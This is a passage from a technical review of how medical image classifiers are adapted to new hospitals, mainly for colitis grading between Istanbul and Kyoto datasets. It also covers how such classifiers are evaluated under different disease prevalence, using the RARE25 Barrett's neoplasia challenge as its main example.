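4. Assign grades to the target images so that the total distance is as small as possible, while giving grade c exactly N × p_c images. N is the number of target images and p_c is the grade's share of them.
5. Train the network for one pass through the data (an epoch), using the source images with their labels and the target images with their pseudo-labels.
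6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the network stops improving on a small set of labelled target images.

Step 4 minimises

Σ Y(c, j) × d(c, j), summed over all grades c and target images j,

where d(c, j) is the squared distance from image j to the centroid of grade c, and Y(c, j) is 1 if image j gets grade c and 0 if it doesn't. Each image must get exactly one grade, and the values of Y for grade c must add up to N × p_c. (The paper's equation has p_c there, but a number of images can't equal a share.)

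Problems that allow only whole-number answers are often too slow to solve for thousands of images. Allowing the solver to split an image between classes, for example 0.6 to Mayo 1 and 0.4 to Mayo 2, turns this one into a linear programme, which can be solved in polynomial time. The constraint matrix is "totally unimodular", a special structure that guarantees the linear programme has a best solution that splits no image, and this solution is also the best for the original problem.

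To see what the constraint does, suppose the network describes each image by one number, and the source centroids for Mayo 0 to 3 are at 0, 10, 20 and 30. The target hospital has three Mayo 0 images (A, B and C) and one image each of Mayo 1, 2 and 3 (D, E and F). Its endoscope makes images look redder, which adds 6 to each image's number.

| Image | True grade | Feature | Squared distance to Mayo 0, 1, 2, 3 | Nearest centroid | With the proportions |
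|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 4 | 16, 36, 256, 676 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 36, 16, 196, 576 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 49, 9, 169, 529 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 16 | 256, 36, 16, 196 | 2 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 26 | 676, 256, 36, 16 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 35 | 1225, 625, 225, 25 | 3 | 3 |

Assigning each image to its nearest centroid gives a total distance of 98 but grades only A and F correctly. If the four grades must contain three, one, one and one images, the smallest possible total is 198, and all six images are graded correctly.

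If every target image's features move by the same amount in the same direction, the total distance changes by the same amount for every assignment that respects the counts, so the best assignment stays the same. Fixing the counts therefore fully cancels a uniform appearance shift, but it can't fully cancel one that affects inflamed tissue more than healthy tissue. Okuo and colleagues assume only that the grades keep roughly the same positions relative to each other.

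An error in the reported proportions spreads to neighbouring grades. If the hospital in the example reported two Mayo 0 and two Mayo 3 images, the method would put C in Mayo 1, D in Mayo 2 and E in Mayo 3, so counting one image in the wrong grade would produce three wrong pseudo-labels.

The proportions affect only the pseudo-labels. During retraining, Okuo and colleagues oversample the rare grades in each batch, so the finished network's probabilities don't reflect Kyoto's proportions. A hospital that knows its own proportions could also correct the finished network's outputs, but Okuo and colleagues don't test this.

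### Results in Istanbul and Kyoto

Okuo and colleagues compared their method with semi-supervised adaptation, which trains on labelled source images, many unlabelled target images and a few labelled target ones. MME reduces the difference between the two hospitals' features, SLA adjusts the source labels, and S3D trains on pairs of similar images. Each used labels for 1%, 3% or 5% of the target training images (about 80, 240 or 400). A simpler method, "proportion loss", penalises the network when its average prediction for a batch differs from the class proportions.

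| Method | Target information used in training | Accuracy, Istanbul to Kyoto | Macro F1 | Accuracy, Kyoto to Istanbul | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 0.267 | 0.218 | 0.561 | 0.289 |
| ADDA | None | 0.407 | 0.318 | 0.495 | 0.440 |
| Proportion loss | Proportions | 0.630 | 0.398 | 0.603 | 0.404 |
| MME | 5% of labels | 0.608 | 0.496 | 0.697 | 0.595 |
| MME with SLA | 5% of labels | 0.656 | 0.527 | 0.703 | 0.595 |
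| S3D | 5% of labels | 0.668 | 0.534 | 0.692 | 0.586 |
| Proportion-constrained pseudo-labels | Proportions | 0.714 | 0.559 | 0.666 | 0.599 |

The improvement over no adaptation and over ADDA is large in both directions, but the lead over the semi-supervised methods is much smaller. In Kyoto this lead is 0.025 in macro F1, or 0.022 over S3D with 3% of labels, which did slightly better than S3D with 5%. In Istanbul it is 0.004, and the paper gives no error bars.

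The proportion method had the highest accuracy in Kyoto, but its macro recall there (0.618) was below the best competing method's (0.639). In Istanbul, nine of the 18 semi-supervised results had higher accuracy than its 0.666, including MME with only 1% of labels (0.670).

Labelling every Kyoto image Mayo 0 would give an accuracy of 0.651, so even an accuracy of 0.714 is modest. The macro F1 of that rule would be only about 0.20, so macro F1 is the better guide here. In the other direction, networks trained on LIMUC's own labels reach an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.79 on LIMUC, at least 0.05 higher than the best adapted networks in the table.

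### What the hospital has to know

Okuo and colleagues present the method as needing no additional annotation, but their experiments used 40 labelled target images, ten per grade, to decide when to stop training. Severe images are so rare in Kyoto that doctors would have to grade about 520 randomly chosen images to find ten, which is more than the 400 or so labels that the competing methods used for training. Staff could shorten the search by starting with patients whose reports mention severe disease. The competing methods apparently used the same 40 images to decide when to stop, so the comparison is fair in this respect.

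Labels used to decide when to stop training can matter more than the choice of method. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, compared many adaptation methods on a large scale and found that the differences in accuracy between them were much smaller than the accuracy developers lost when they had to choose a network without target labels. Nobody has reported how the proportion method performs in Kyoto without those forty images.

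The proportions in the experiments were also more accurate than a real hospital's would be, because Okuo and colleagues calculated them from the true label of every target image. They suggest that hospitals can take proportions from diagnostic reports or epidemiological studies, but colitis reports would give the proportion of patients with each diagnosis, not the proportion of images. If a hospital's records showed severe disease in 10% of patients and it used that figure for its images, at least four fifths of the pseudo-labels for Mayo 3 would be wrong.

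The team tested less accurate proportions by adding random errors. The table shows macro F1 for each total error, which is the sum of the absolute errors over the four grades.

| Total error in the proportions | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul to Kyoto | 0.559 | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.521 |
| Kyoto to Istanbul | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.564 | 0.576 |

The method degrades slowly, but its lead over the semi-supervised methods was small to begin with. In Istanbul an error of 0.01 puts it behind MME with 5% of labels, and in Kyoto an error of 0.1 puts it behind S3D. The Istanbul score also rises from 0.564 to 0.576 as the error doubles, which suggests that chance alone moves these results by 0.01 or more. The method's lead of 0.004 in Istanbul is therefore too small to be meaningful.

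The tested errors are all smaller than the difference between the two hospitals. Assuming that Kyoto had LIMUC's proportions would give a total error of 0.27.

A hospital could estimate its class proportions by grading a random sample of its images. The total error would average about 0.05 with 400 independent images from Kyoto, and about 0.1 with 120. At an error of 0.05, the proportion method scores 0.538 in Kyoto and 0.564 in Istanbul. The best semi-supervised methods, which train on about 400 labels, score 0.534 and 0.595. A hospital that has to grade 400 images to learn its proportions therefore seems to gain little by using the labels only for that purpose. It could also train on them, and Okuo and colleagues propose combining the two approaches in future work.

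### Ranges, rankings and smaller groups

Others had used target proportions in domain adaptation before Okuo and colleagues, who call this use novel. *General Domain Adaptation Through Proportional Progressive Pseudo Labeling* (2020) uses guessed or known proportions to exclude doubtful pseudo-labels. In medical imaging, *Source-Relaxed Domain Adaptation for Image Segmentation* (2020) guides a network with an estimate of how much of each scan belongs to each class.

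The closest precedent is *Prior Knowledge Guided Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Lu and Ling, 2022). Its method also chooses pseudo-labels for all target images together, but the hospital, or whoever supplies the information, can give a range for each class's proportion or just rank the classes from most to least common. If these constraints contradict each other, the method penalises violations instead of failing. It also makes images whose pseudo-labels changed agree with their nearest neighbours.

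Sun and colleagues tested this on pictures of everyday objects. In one dataset, the common classes at the source were rare at the target and vice versa. An existing method called SHOT had an average per-class accuracy of 63.2%. Adding exact proportions raised this to 66.6%, and ranges of 10% either side of the true share raised it to 66.4%. With ranges of 50%, accuracy was 64.8%. A ranking alone gave 66.2%.

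Ranges would suit colitis records, which can put bounds on the share of severe images but not give its exact value. Rankings might help less than they did here because Istanbul and Kyoto have the same ranking, with the most images in Mayo 0, followed by Mayo 1, 2 and 3. A ranking could still rule out some absurd results, such as more Mayo 3 images than Mayo 2.

Sun and colleagues estimated the class proportions in another dataset, Visda, from a labelled sample of only 0.5% of the target images. The estimates were off by 15.5% on average and by 47.5% for the worst class. Using them still raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.1%, while using the exact proportions raised it to 86.1%.

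Researchers differ on when it helps to know the target's class proportions. *Multi-Source Deep Domain Adaptation with Weak Supervision for Time-Series Sensor Data* (2020) argues that they add information only if they differ from the source's. That makes sense for its method, which also matches features, because a network with matched features already tends to predict the source's proportions. But Sun and colleagues also saw gains on ordinary benchmarks, where proportions differ less. Changes in appearance can distort how many images a network puts in each class, as the redder endoscope did in the six-image example. Constraining the counts corrects this even if both hospitals have the same proportions.

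If the class proportions are unknown, a method can estimate them first. *Contrastive Conditional Alignment based on Label Shift Calibration for Imbalanced Domain Adaptation* (2024) does this and then uses the estimate to adjust its pseudo-labels. A change in the images' appearance can distort the estimate.

Even exact class proportions give very little information about any single image. In *Learning from Label Proportions and Covariate-shifted Instances*, Singh, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study what a model can learn from labelled source examples and groups of target examples for which only the average label is known. They prove that, given enough groups of k examples, a model's error on single examples is at most 16k times its error on the group averages. They also show that some loss from using larger groups is unavoidable. This is only an analogy for medical image classifiers, because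 the proof concerns predicting numbers rather than classes and assumes a different kind of shift. Okuo and colleagues treat all of a hospital's images as a single group. Information about smaller groups, such as each patient's images, should be more useful, and hospitals already have some of it.

### Learning from each patient's worst grade

Yamaguchi and colleagues train on the worst grade in each patient's report. This grade is an upper limit for all the patient's images, and at least one image should reach it.

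The method first trains a network on the source hospital's images, which are labelled with a grade for each image and the worst grade for each patient. The network learns both to grade single images and to predict a patient's worst grade from all of their images. For the second task it uses three learned vectors, called aggregation tokens, each meant to pick out images of a particular severity. A token gives more weight to images whose features resemble it, and the network averages the patient's images with these weights. If one image out of 30 shows an ulcer, the token for severe disease should give almost all its weight to that image.

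The team then freezes the tokens and the classifiers and trains a new encoder for the target hospital. The classifiers can predict a Kyoto patient's recorded grade correctly only if this encoder gives ulcerated Kyoto images features similar to those the token learned to detect in Istanbul images. The method also matches the two hospitals' features adversarially, as in ADDA.

A third part of the training deals with impossible grades. Whenever the network gives a target image a higher grade than the patient's report allows, a triplet loss pulls the image's features towards the average source image of one grade (the positive) and away from that of a higher grade (the negative):

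loss = max(distance to the positive − distance to the negative + margin, 0).

If an image from a Mayo 1 patient lies 5 units from the Mayo 1 average and 3 from the Mayo 3 average, and the margin is 1, the loss is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. The loss reaches zero once the image is at least 1 unit closer to the Mayo 1 average than to the Mayo 3 average.

The table shows what each part contributed.

| Training | Accuracy, Istanbul to Kyoto | Macro F1 | Accuracy, Kyoto to Istanbul | Macro F1 |
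|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.237 | 0.212 | 0.580 | 0.344 |
| Adversarial matching | 0.521 | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.529 |
| Matching and tokens | 0.658 | 0.576 | 0.705 | 0.605 |
| Matching, tokens and triplet loss | 0.714 | 0.603 | 0.706 | 0.594 |

Adding the tokens, and with them the patients' grades, raised macro F1 by 0.21 in Kyoto and 0.08 in Istanbul. The triplet loss helped in Kyoto but slightly lowered macro F1 in Istanbul. This fits the opposite errors of the two unadapted networks. The Istanbul network's grades are too high and often exceed the limits set by the reports. The Kyoto network's Mayo 0 predictions never exceed them, so the triplet loss has little to correct.

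The full method roughly matched or outperformed the proportion method on both measures. In Kyoto, its macro F1 was 0.603, clearly higher than the 0.534 of the best semi-supervised method with 5% of labels. In Istanbul, its macro F1 was about the same as that of the best semi-supervised method (0.594 against 0.595). Its quadratic weighted kappa was higher than that of every competing method, at 0.746 in Kyoto and 0.787 in Istanbul.

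The Kyoto result is also more realistic than the one for the proportion method. The patients' grades in Kyoto came from routine reports, and adaptation ran for a fixed 150 epochs, so it didn't need labelled images to decide when to stop. The paper doesn't explain how the team chose 150. In Istanbul, the worst grades came from the image labels, so the two always matched. Grades from real reports sometimes wouldn't match the image labels, for example if the doctor saw an ulcer but nobody kept a picture of it.

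### A few labelled images

A hospital can help most directly by labelling some of its images. The obvious way to use these is plain training, in which developers add them to the source images and train as usual. More elaborate methods often do worse.

In an early example, Harada, Bise and colleagues (2023) classified small patches of cervical tissue from two hospitals as normal, mildly abnormal or severely abnormal (*Cluster-Guided Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Imbalanced Medical Image Classification*). At the source hospital, 89% of 163,877 patches were normal and only 3% were mildly abnormal. They measured performance by the average Dice coefficient, which is the same as macro F1 for classification. Training on source labels alone scored 0.474, and plain training with some target labels scored 0.562. The five existing adaptation methods they tested, including DANN and MME, scored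 between 0.467 and 0.513 with the same target labels.

Harada and colleagues' method scored 0.590. It divides the target patches into 30 clusters by their features, then splits any cluster that contains labelled patches of different classes. It also splits clusters that are too big for their class's share of the labelled patches. If mildly abnormal tissue makes up 3% of the labelled patches, for instance, a cluster labelled as mildly abnormal shouldn't contain 20% of all patches. During training, unlabelled patches move towards the labelled patch in their cluster. The score for the rarest class rose only slightly, from 0.182 to 0.194.

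According to the paper, this splitting step requires the labelled patches to have about the same class proportions as the rest. A random sample usually meets this requirement, but a sample with equal numbers from each class doesn't, and it also doesn't show the hospital's proportions.

Clusters are also a poor description of disease severity, which changes gradually. Harada, Bise and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking-Guided Semi-Supervised Domain Adaptation for Severity Classification*, therefore have the network give each image a severity score and train it to put pairs of images in the right order. The probability that image i is more severe than image j is

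1 / (1 + exp(−(score_i − score_j))).

Some of the pairs contain one image from each hospital, which puts both hospitals' scores on the same scale. Suppose a Kyoto Mayo 2 image scores 1.0 and an Istanbul Mayo 1 image scores 1.5. The network gives the correct order a probability of 0.38. Training raises the Kyoto image's score and lowers the Istanbul image's score, and once the Kyoto image scores 1.5 higher, the probability is 0.82.

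The method fits four overlapping bell curves, one per grade, to the scores of the unlabelled target images. It then moves each image's score towards the average source scores of the grades the image probably belongs to. The curve fitting could go wrong where a grade is as rare as Mayo 3 in Kyoto, because the curve meant for that grade might instead fit part of a more common one.

The team used ten labelled images per grade for training and another ten per grade to decide when to stop training. They also tested the method on photographs of the retina with five grades of diabetic retinopathy, using the DDR dataset as the source and FGADR as the target.

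| Method | Accuracy, Istanbul to Kyoto | Macro F1 | Accuracy, DDR to FGADR | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 0.369 | 0.288 | 0.323 | 0.248 |
| Plain training with target labels | 0.582 | 0.444 | 0.422 | 0.367 |
| MME | 0.613 | 0.477 | 0.420 | 0.356 |
| CDAC | 0.599 | 0.430 | 0.404 | 0.351 |
| SLA | 0.540 | 0.441 | 0.383 | 0.310 |
| ORUDA (designed for ordered grades) | 0.555 | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.289 |
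| Cross-domain ranking | 0.611 | 0.494 | 0.470 | 0.407 |

Just adding forty Kyoto images to the training data raised macro F1 by 0.156, and the ranking method raised it by another 0.050. On the retinal photographs, plain training had a higher macro F1 than all four existing adaptation methods, and on the colitis images only MME beat it. A hospital with a few labelled images should try plain training before anything more complicated.

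The labels here cost more than their number suggests. Twenty severe images for training and stopping would require grading about 1,040 random Kyoto images.

### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to reduce the number of images doctors have to label by having the network choose which ones. A common rule is to choose the images it is least certain about. But if the class proportions it assumes don't match the new hospital's, it may choose mostly images of common grades.

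In *Active Learning under Label Shift*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020; a different Zhao from the one in the previous section) first divide each batch of labels equally among the predicted classes and choose the images with the most uncertain predictions within each. They then weight the labelled images in training so that each class counts in proportion to its estimated share at the target. They balance the labels first because adding a few extra examples of a rare class takes little effort and avoids the very large weights that the class would otherwise need.

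Forty random Kyoto images would contain less than one severe image on average. If doctors instead used the invented colitis classifier from the section on estimating proportions and graded ten images from each predicted grade, about four of the ten predicted as Mayo 3 would be severe. The real Istanbul network would do worse, because it grades too many Kyoto images as severe. A sample chosen by predicted grade also can't be used directly to estimate the hospital's proportions.

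On everyday photographs and pictures of birds, Zhao and colleagues needed up to 60% fewer labels than with ordinary active learning. They also found that active learning becomes less effective when proportions differ a lot. Combes, Coeurjolly and Derville (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Active Learning under Simulated Class Imbalance and Label Shift*, using simulations that varied class imbalance and the shift in proportions separately. Choosing images by uncertainty or variety usually matched or beat random choice, even with highly imbalanced classes, but it became less efficient when proportions shifted strongly. Their task was to mark regions within images rather than grade whole images.

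The number of labels matters too. According to *Direct Acquisition Optimization for Low-Budget Active Learning* (2024), almost all popular methods fail to beat random choice when less than 1% of the images have labels. In Kyoto, 1% is about 80 training images, twice the number of labels that the ranking method trained on. With larger budgets, the results on medical images are better:

- For outlining structures in scans with 5% or 6% of the data labelled, *From Cold Start to Active Learning* (2026) reports a Dice score of up to 0.941, compared with 0.919 for random choice.
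- In bladder cancer pathology, Fuster, Khoraminia and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning Based Domain Adaptation for Tissue Segmentation of Histopathological Images*, adapted a network to new data and got similar F1 scores with 59% of the training set.

Doctors may find it easier to grade a whole examination than single images from many patients, but the labelled images will be less varied. *Cluster Entropy* (2023) takes this approach in pathology, choosing one whole slide at a time for a pathologist to annotate. For colitis, the reports could guide the choice of examination, since only patients with a worst grade of 3 should have severe images.

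Guo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Transport Weights*, jointly choose which target images to label and how to weight the source images. Their method searches for a weighted set of labelled images that represents the target hospital well without relying too heavily on a few of them, and it has a bound on the error. Nobody has yet tested any of these selection methods on the Istanbul and Kyoto images.

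### Comparing what the methods need

The next table compares the colitis methods by what the target hospital must supply. All of them also need the labelled source images during retraining, which are easy to get from a public dataset like LIMUC but may be difficult to get if another hospital owns them.

| Method | Results from | What the target hospital supplies | Macro F1, Istanbul to Kyoto | Macro F1, Kyoto to Istanbul |
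|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | Harada and colleagues, 2026 | 10 images per grade for training, 10 for stopping | 0.444 | Not tested |
| Cross-domain ranking | Harada and colleagues, 2026 | The same | 0.494 | Not tested |
| S3D | Okuo and colleagues | Labels for about 400 images, 10 images per grade for stopping | 0.534 | 0.586 |
| Proportion-constrained pseudo-labels | Okuo and colleagues | Share of images in each grade, 10 images per grade for stopping | 0.559 | 0.599 |
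| Worst grades | Yamaguchi and colleagues | Each patient's recorded worst grade, and which images belong to whom | 0.603 | 0.594 |

For colitis, retraining with the worst grade in each group of images seems the best choice, because hospitals already record these grades and the results are at least as good as with class proportions or a few labelled images. Hospitals may not have such records for other diseases, in which case they could use proportions or labelled images instead.

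Small differences between rows from different papers mean little, because even the baselines differ. Without adaptation, the Istanbul network's accuracy in Kyoto is 0.237 in the paper by Yamaguchi and colleagues, 0.267 in the one by Okuo and colleagues, and 0.369 in the 2026 study by Harada and colleagues, who used a larger network. ADDA scores 0.521 in Yamaguchi's paper and 0.407 in Okuo's. Those two papers report identical accuracies and macro F1 scores for MME, CDAC and S3D, so these results probably come from a single set of experiments.

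Neither the proportion paper nor the worst-grade paper compares its method with plain training on the same 400 labels, although such training did better than most adaptation methods elsewhere. Nobody has tested the unadapted Istanbul network with its outputs corrected for Kyoto's proportions, either. Because that network was trained on balanced grades, the correction would multiply its probability for Mayo 3 by 0.08, which might fix many errors without retraining.

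One research group at Kyushu University produced both colitis papers in the table that need no training labels, as well as both papers by Harada's team. Bise is an author of all four. The Kyoto images are private, so other researchers can't easily repeat the experiments. The Endo-UC dataset from Ghatwary and colleagues could provide an independent test. One team of gastroenterologists graded all its images, including those that already had grades, which should remove most of the grading shift between sources. The task also leaves room for improvement, since ResNet50, a standard network, reached an accuracy of only 0.60 on 311 of the dataset's low-resolution images.

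## Testing a classifier where the disease is rarer or more common

A hospital that has corrected or retrained a classifier still has to measure how well it works. Disease is often far more common in the available test images than among the hospital's own patients, because researchers add images showing disease so that they have enough to measure recall. This enrichment distorts positive predictive value, sometimes by a factor of ten, but not recall, specificity or AUROC, as long as the added images look like those the hospital would see.

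### Recalculating predictive value

Suppose a share π of a hospital's images show the disease. Then

positive predictive value = recall × π / [recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)],

where the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy images that the classifier flags (1 − specificity). Recall and the false-alarm rate can come from an enriched test set, but π has to come from the hospital.

With several grades, the calculation uses the whole confusion matrix. The invented colitis classifier from the section on estimating proportions predicts Mayo 3 for 75% of Mayo 3 images and 15% of Mayo 2 images. Its Mayo 3 predictions would be right 78% of the time in Istanbul but 41% in Kyoto.

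If the disease is more common than in the test set, a larger share of the images that the classifier doesn't flag will show disease. For example, suppose a detector has a recall of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Where 10% of all images show disease, 2.4% of the unflagged ones do. At a referral centre where 40% of all images show disease, 13% of the unflagged ones do.

Estimates of positive predictive value need a range. If a detector with 90% recall flags 6 of 300 healthy test images, its estimated false-alarm rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.7% to 4.3%. At a prevalence of 1%, the estimated positive predictive value is 31%, but the true value could be between 17% and 55% even if recall and prevalence are known exactly. If prevalence is actually 0.5%, the estimate drops to 18%.

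A hospital should therefore look for the recall in each class, the number of images used to measure it, and the AUROC. It also needs the predictive value, or the expected cost described earlier, calculated for its own class proportions.

### The RARE25 challenge

People with Barrett's oesophagus have regular endoscopies to look for dysplasia (precancerous changes) or early cancer, together called neoplasia. Fewer than 1% a year develop cancer, so almost all the images show Barrett's without neoplasia. Eindhoven University of Technology and Amsterdam University Medical Centers organised RARE25, a 2025 competition to detect neoplasia when few images show it. Their report, *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, describes three sets of images, all taken with the same model of Olympus endoscopy system.

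| Images | Source | Normal | Neoplastic | Neoplastic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 2 Dutch centres | 2,937 | 158 | 5.1% |
| Hidden validation set | 12-centre consortium | 1,040 | 103 | 9.0% |
| Hidden test set | 12-centre consortium | 23,176 | 3,232 | 12.2% |

The organisers describe the hidden sets as reflecting the low prevalence of routine surveillance, but 12.2% is far above it. To make the proportions more realistic, they resampled the test images, keeping every normal one and drawing neoplastic ones at random, with replacement, until there was one for every 100 normal images (about 232 in all). They did this 1,000 times and took the median score.

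The main metric was positive predictive value at 90% recall. To calculate it, the organisers set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged 90% of the neoplastic images, then measured the share of flagged images that were neoplastic.

Eleven teams from seven countries completed the final test. The winner, team IMSY from the German Cancer Research Center, combined the predictions of 40 networks. Its positive predictive value at 90% recall was 0.320 on the full test set and 0.035 at 100:1, where no team reached 0.04.

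The change in proportions explains this drop. At 90% recall, IMSY's classifier flagged about 2,909 of the 3,232 neoplastic images. If these were 32.0% of all flagged images, it also flagged about 6,181 normal ones, a false-alarm rate of 26.7%. At 100:1, the same threshold would flag 209 of 232 neoplastic images and the same 6,181 normal ones, so the predictive value would be 0.033. The reported median is slightly higher, probably because the threshold that gives 90% recall varies between draws.

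The next table applies the same recall and false-alarm rate to other proportions.

| Proportions | Positive predictive value | False alarms per neoplastic image flagged | Unflagged images that are neoplastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 0.77 | 0.3 | 12% |
| Full test set (12.2% neoplastic) | 0.32 | 2.1 | 1.9% |
| Training set (5.1%) | 0.15 | 5.5 | 0.7% |
| 100:1 | 0.033 | 30 | 0.14% |

A developer who tested this classifier on equal numbers of normal and neoplastic images could accurately report that three quarters of its alarms were correct, but in surveillance, where neoplasia is rarer, about one in 30 would be. Changing the class proportions wouldn't change its AUROC, which was 0.920 on the full test set.

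Some teams barely beat chance on the main metric. On the full test set, the winner scored 52% higher than the fifth-ranked team, which scored about 0.21. The tenth-ranked team scored about 0.14, while flagging images at random would score 0.12. To catch 90% of the neoplastic images, the tenth team's classifier had to flag roughly three quarters of the normal ones.

### What else lowered the scores

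Class proportions explain only part of the gap between the teams' own tests and the final results. Team AJLG_ETRI measured a positive predictive value of 0.25 at 90% recall when it cross-validated on the training set (repeatedly training on part of the set and testing on the rest). Moving from the training set's proportions to 100:1 would reduce this to about 0.06, but the team's final score was below 0.04. The rest of the drop must have other causes, such as differences between centres. Some training images also had compression artefacts from anonymisation, which the test images lacked.

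Chance in the teams' own tests is another likely cause. One fifth of the training set contains only about 32 neoplastic images, so the three or four that a network scores lowest determine the threshold for 90% recall.

The second-placed team, UT from the University of Tokyo, had an AUROC of 0.946 in cross-validation but 0.771 on a separate development set. AUROC doesn't depend on class proportions, so the development images must have been harder for UT's network. On the final test set, UT's AUROC was again close to the winner's.

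UT also ranked first on a third metric, the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages positive predictive value over all levels of recall. Its median score at 100:1 was 0.532, but its predictive value at 90% recall was only about 0.03, so its average predictive value below 90% recall must have been nearly 0.6. A hospital that accepted a lower recall could avoid most false alarms, but the classifier would then mainly find obvious lesions, which doctors are more likely to notice without help. All teams detected the clearly visible cancers shown in the report, and most struggled with very subtle ones.

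The ranking is also uncertain. IMSY came first on the main metric in 60% of the resampled test sets and UT in 30%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the resampling treated images from the same patient as independent and used the same normal images every time.

The 100:1 ratio is an approximation. *Task & Evaluation*, a page for the 2026 edition (RARE26), puts early neoplasia at roughly 1 in 100 surveillance cases, but the organisers apply the ratio to images. As with colitis, the proportion of images can differ from the proportion of cases, because a patient with neoplasia may contribute many images that show the lesion or only one. Drawing neoplastic images at random also keeps the mix of subtle and obvious lesions found in the consortium's archives. If the lesions seen in routine surveillance are subtler, recall at a given threshold will be lower there than in the test.

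### Why recalibration couldn't change the ranking

IMSY used affine scaling to recalibrate its combined score for the expected 1:100 proportions. This couldn't have affected any of the three metrics, because they depend only on how a classifier ranks the images.

Suppose a network trained on balanced classes gives three images scores of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.20. Correcting for a ratio of 1:100 multiplies the odds by 0.01, which changes the scores to 0.083, 0.015 and 0.0025 but keeps their order. A threshold of 0.5 flags the first two images before the correction, and a threshold of 0.01 flags the same two afterwards. The threshold for the challenge metric is chosen using the test labels, so it adjusts to the corrected scores.

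Recalibrating each network before averaging can change the order. If two networks give one image 0.90 and 0.10 and another image 0.60 and 0.60, the second has the higher average. After each score is corrected separately, the averages are 0.042 and 0.015, so the first image ranks higher. But IMSY recalibrated after combining the networks. (With four Mayo grades, even a correction to the final probabilities can change how images rank for one grade, because it also depends on the probabilities of the other grades.)

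The challenge report nevertheless lists calibration among the strategies of the top systems. Team MEDAI reported its best results, including an AUROC of 0.893, after adding Platt scaling, but Platt scaling with a positive slope can't raise AUROC because it doesn't change how images are ranked. RARE26's page contains a similar mistake. It compares two classifiers that each find 9 of 10 neoplastic images among 1,000. One also flags 90 normal images, for a positive predictive value of 9%, and the other flags 20, for 31%. The page calls the second classifier "better-calibrated", but it is actually better at ranking neoplastic images above normal ones.

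Calibration matters when a hospital has to choose a threshold without knowing which images are neoplastic. Challenge organizers could test this by asking teams for yes-or-no decisions and calculating the expected cost of those decisions at 100:1.

### Would anomaly detection help?

All eleven teams trained classifiers on labelled images of both classes. The organisers suggest trying anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal Barrett's tissue looks like and flags anything that looks different. They call this approach "prevalence-agnostic" and expect it may work better when class proportions change.

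The better argument for anomaly detection is that neoplastic images are scarce. The training set has 2,937 normal images but only 158 neoplastic ones, too few to show every form of early cancer. An anomaly detector could in principle flag a form that nobody has labelled.

An anomaly detector wouldn't remove the effect of prevalence on predictive value. With 90% recall and a 27% false-alarm rate, it would have a predictive value of 3.3% when healthy images outnumber diseased ones 100 to 1. To reach 31%, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 2%, the same as any other classifier with that recall.

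Anomaly detection may also raise more false alarms. The challenge report notes that healthy tissue varies widely, unlike the factory products on which engineers often test the method. A model trained on normal images from two centres might flag unfamiliar lighting or harmless inflammation at the others. It could also miss early neoplasia, which can look almost normal. Training only on normal images would also leave out the 158 neoplastic images, the most direct evidence of what to look for. Combining anomaly scores with some labelled training, as the organisers also suggest, seems more promising.

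RARE25 provides no evidence either way. According to its *Overview & Goals*, RARE26 added a large set of unlabelled images to encourage methods that don't need labels. The organisers planned to announce its results at the MICCAI 2026 conference in Strasbourg.

### How many local cases a hospital needs

Before using a classifier, a hospital can test it on its own labelled images. The table gives the approximate number of independent images needed for a 95% confidence interval of a given width. The last column shows how many randomly selected images staff would have to label if the prevalence were 1%.

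| Measure | Precision | Images needed | Random images to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall near 90% | ±10 points | 35 diseased | 3,500 |
| Recall near 90% | ±5 points | 140 diseased | 14,000 |
| False-alarm rate near 27% | ±5 points | 300 healthy | 300 |
| False-alarm rate near 2% | ±0.5 points | 3,000 healthy | 3,000 |

Measuring recall for a rare disease by random sampling requires a very large number of images. It is more efficient to take diseased images from patients with a confirmed diagnosis and healthy ones from a random sample, then combine the two results, weighted by the local prevalence. The diseased patients should be as varied as those the hospital normally sees, because a sample of only advanced cancers, for example, would make recall look too high.

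Setting a threshold also requires many diseased images. If a hospital has 20 and chooses the threshold that flags 18 of them, recall among future patients could plausibly be from 68% to 97%. With 103 diseased images, the number in RARE25's validation set, the range is about 83% to 95%.

### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the classifier runs on new patients' images but doctors don't see its output. Unlike a test on archived images, the trial includes the blurred or dirty images that dataset builders remove, and it uses the hospital's real class proportions.

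Suppose IMSY's classifier ran on 1,000 Barrett's images, ten of them neoplastic. It would flag about nine of those ten and 264 of the 990 without neoplasia. Doctors could measure the positive predictive value by reviewing only the 273 flagged images, but the estimate would be imprecise because only nine of them would be true detections.

Recall is harder to measure, because the missed image is one of 727 that the classifier didn't flag. If doctors reviewed 300 of these at random, they would most likely find no neoplasia. Finding none would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1% of unflagged images, or seven missed cases, which would put recall at about 55%. Later biopsies can reveal some missed cases, but only in patients who are biopsied.

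A silent trial also can't show how doctors respond to alarms. With 30 false alarms for every real one, doctors may start to ignore all of them.

### Monitoring after deployment

Class proportions can change while a classifier is in use, for example when flu becomes more common in winter. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found a plan for monitoring after deployment in only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. Many changes in performance therefore probably go unrecorded. The drops in predictive value described in earlier sections, such as the one for knee MRI in São Paulo, come from research datasets, not records of routine use.

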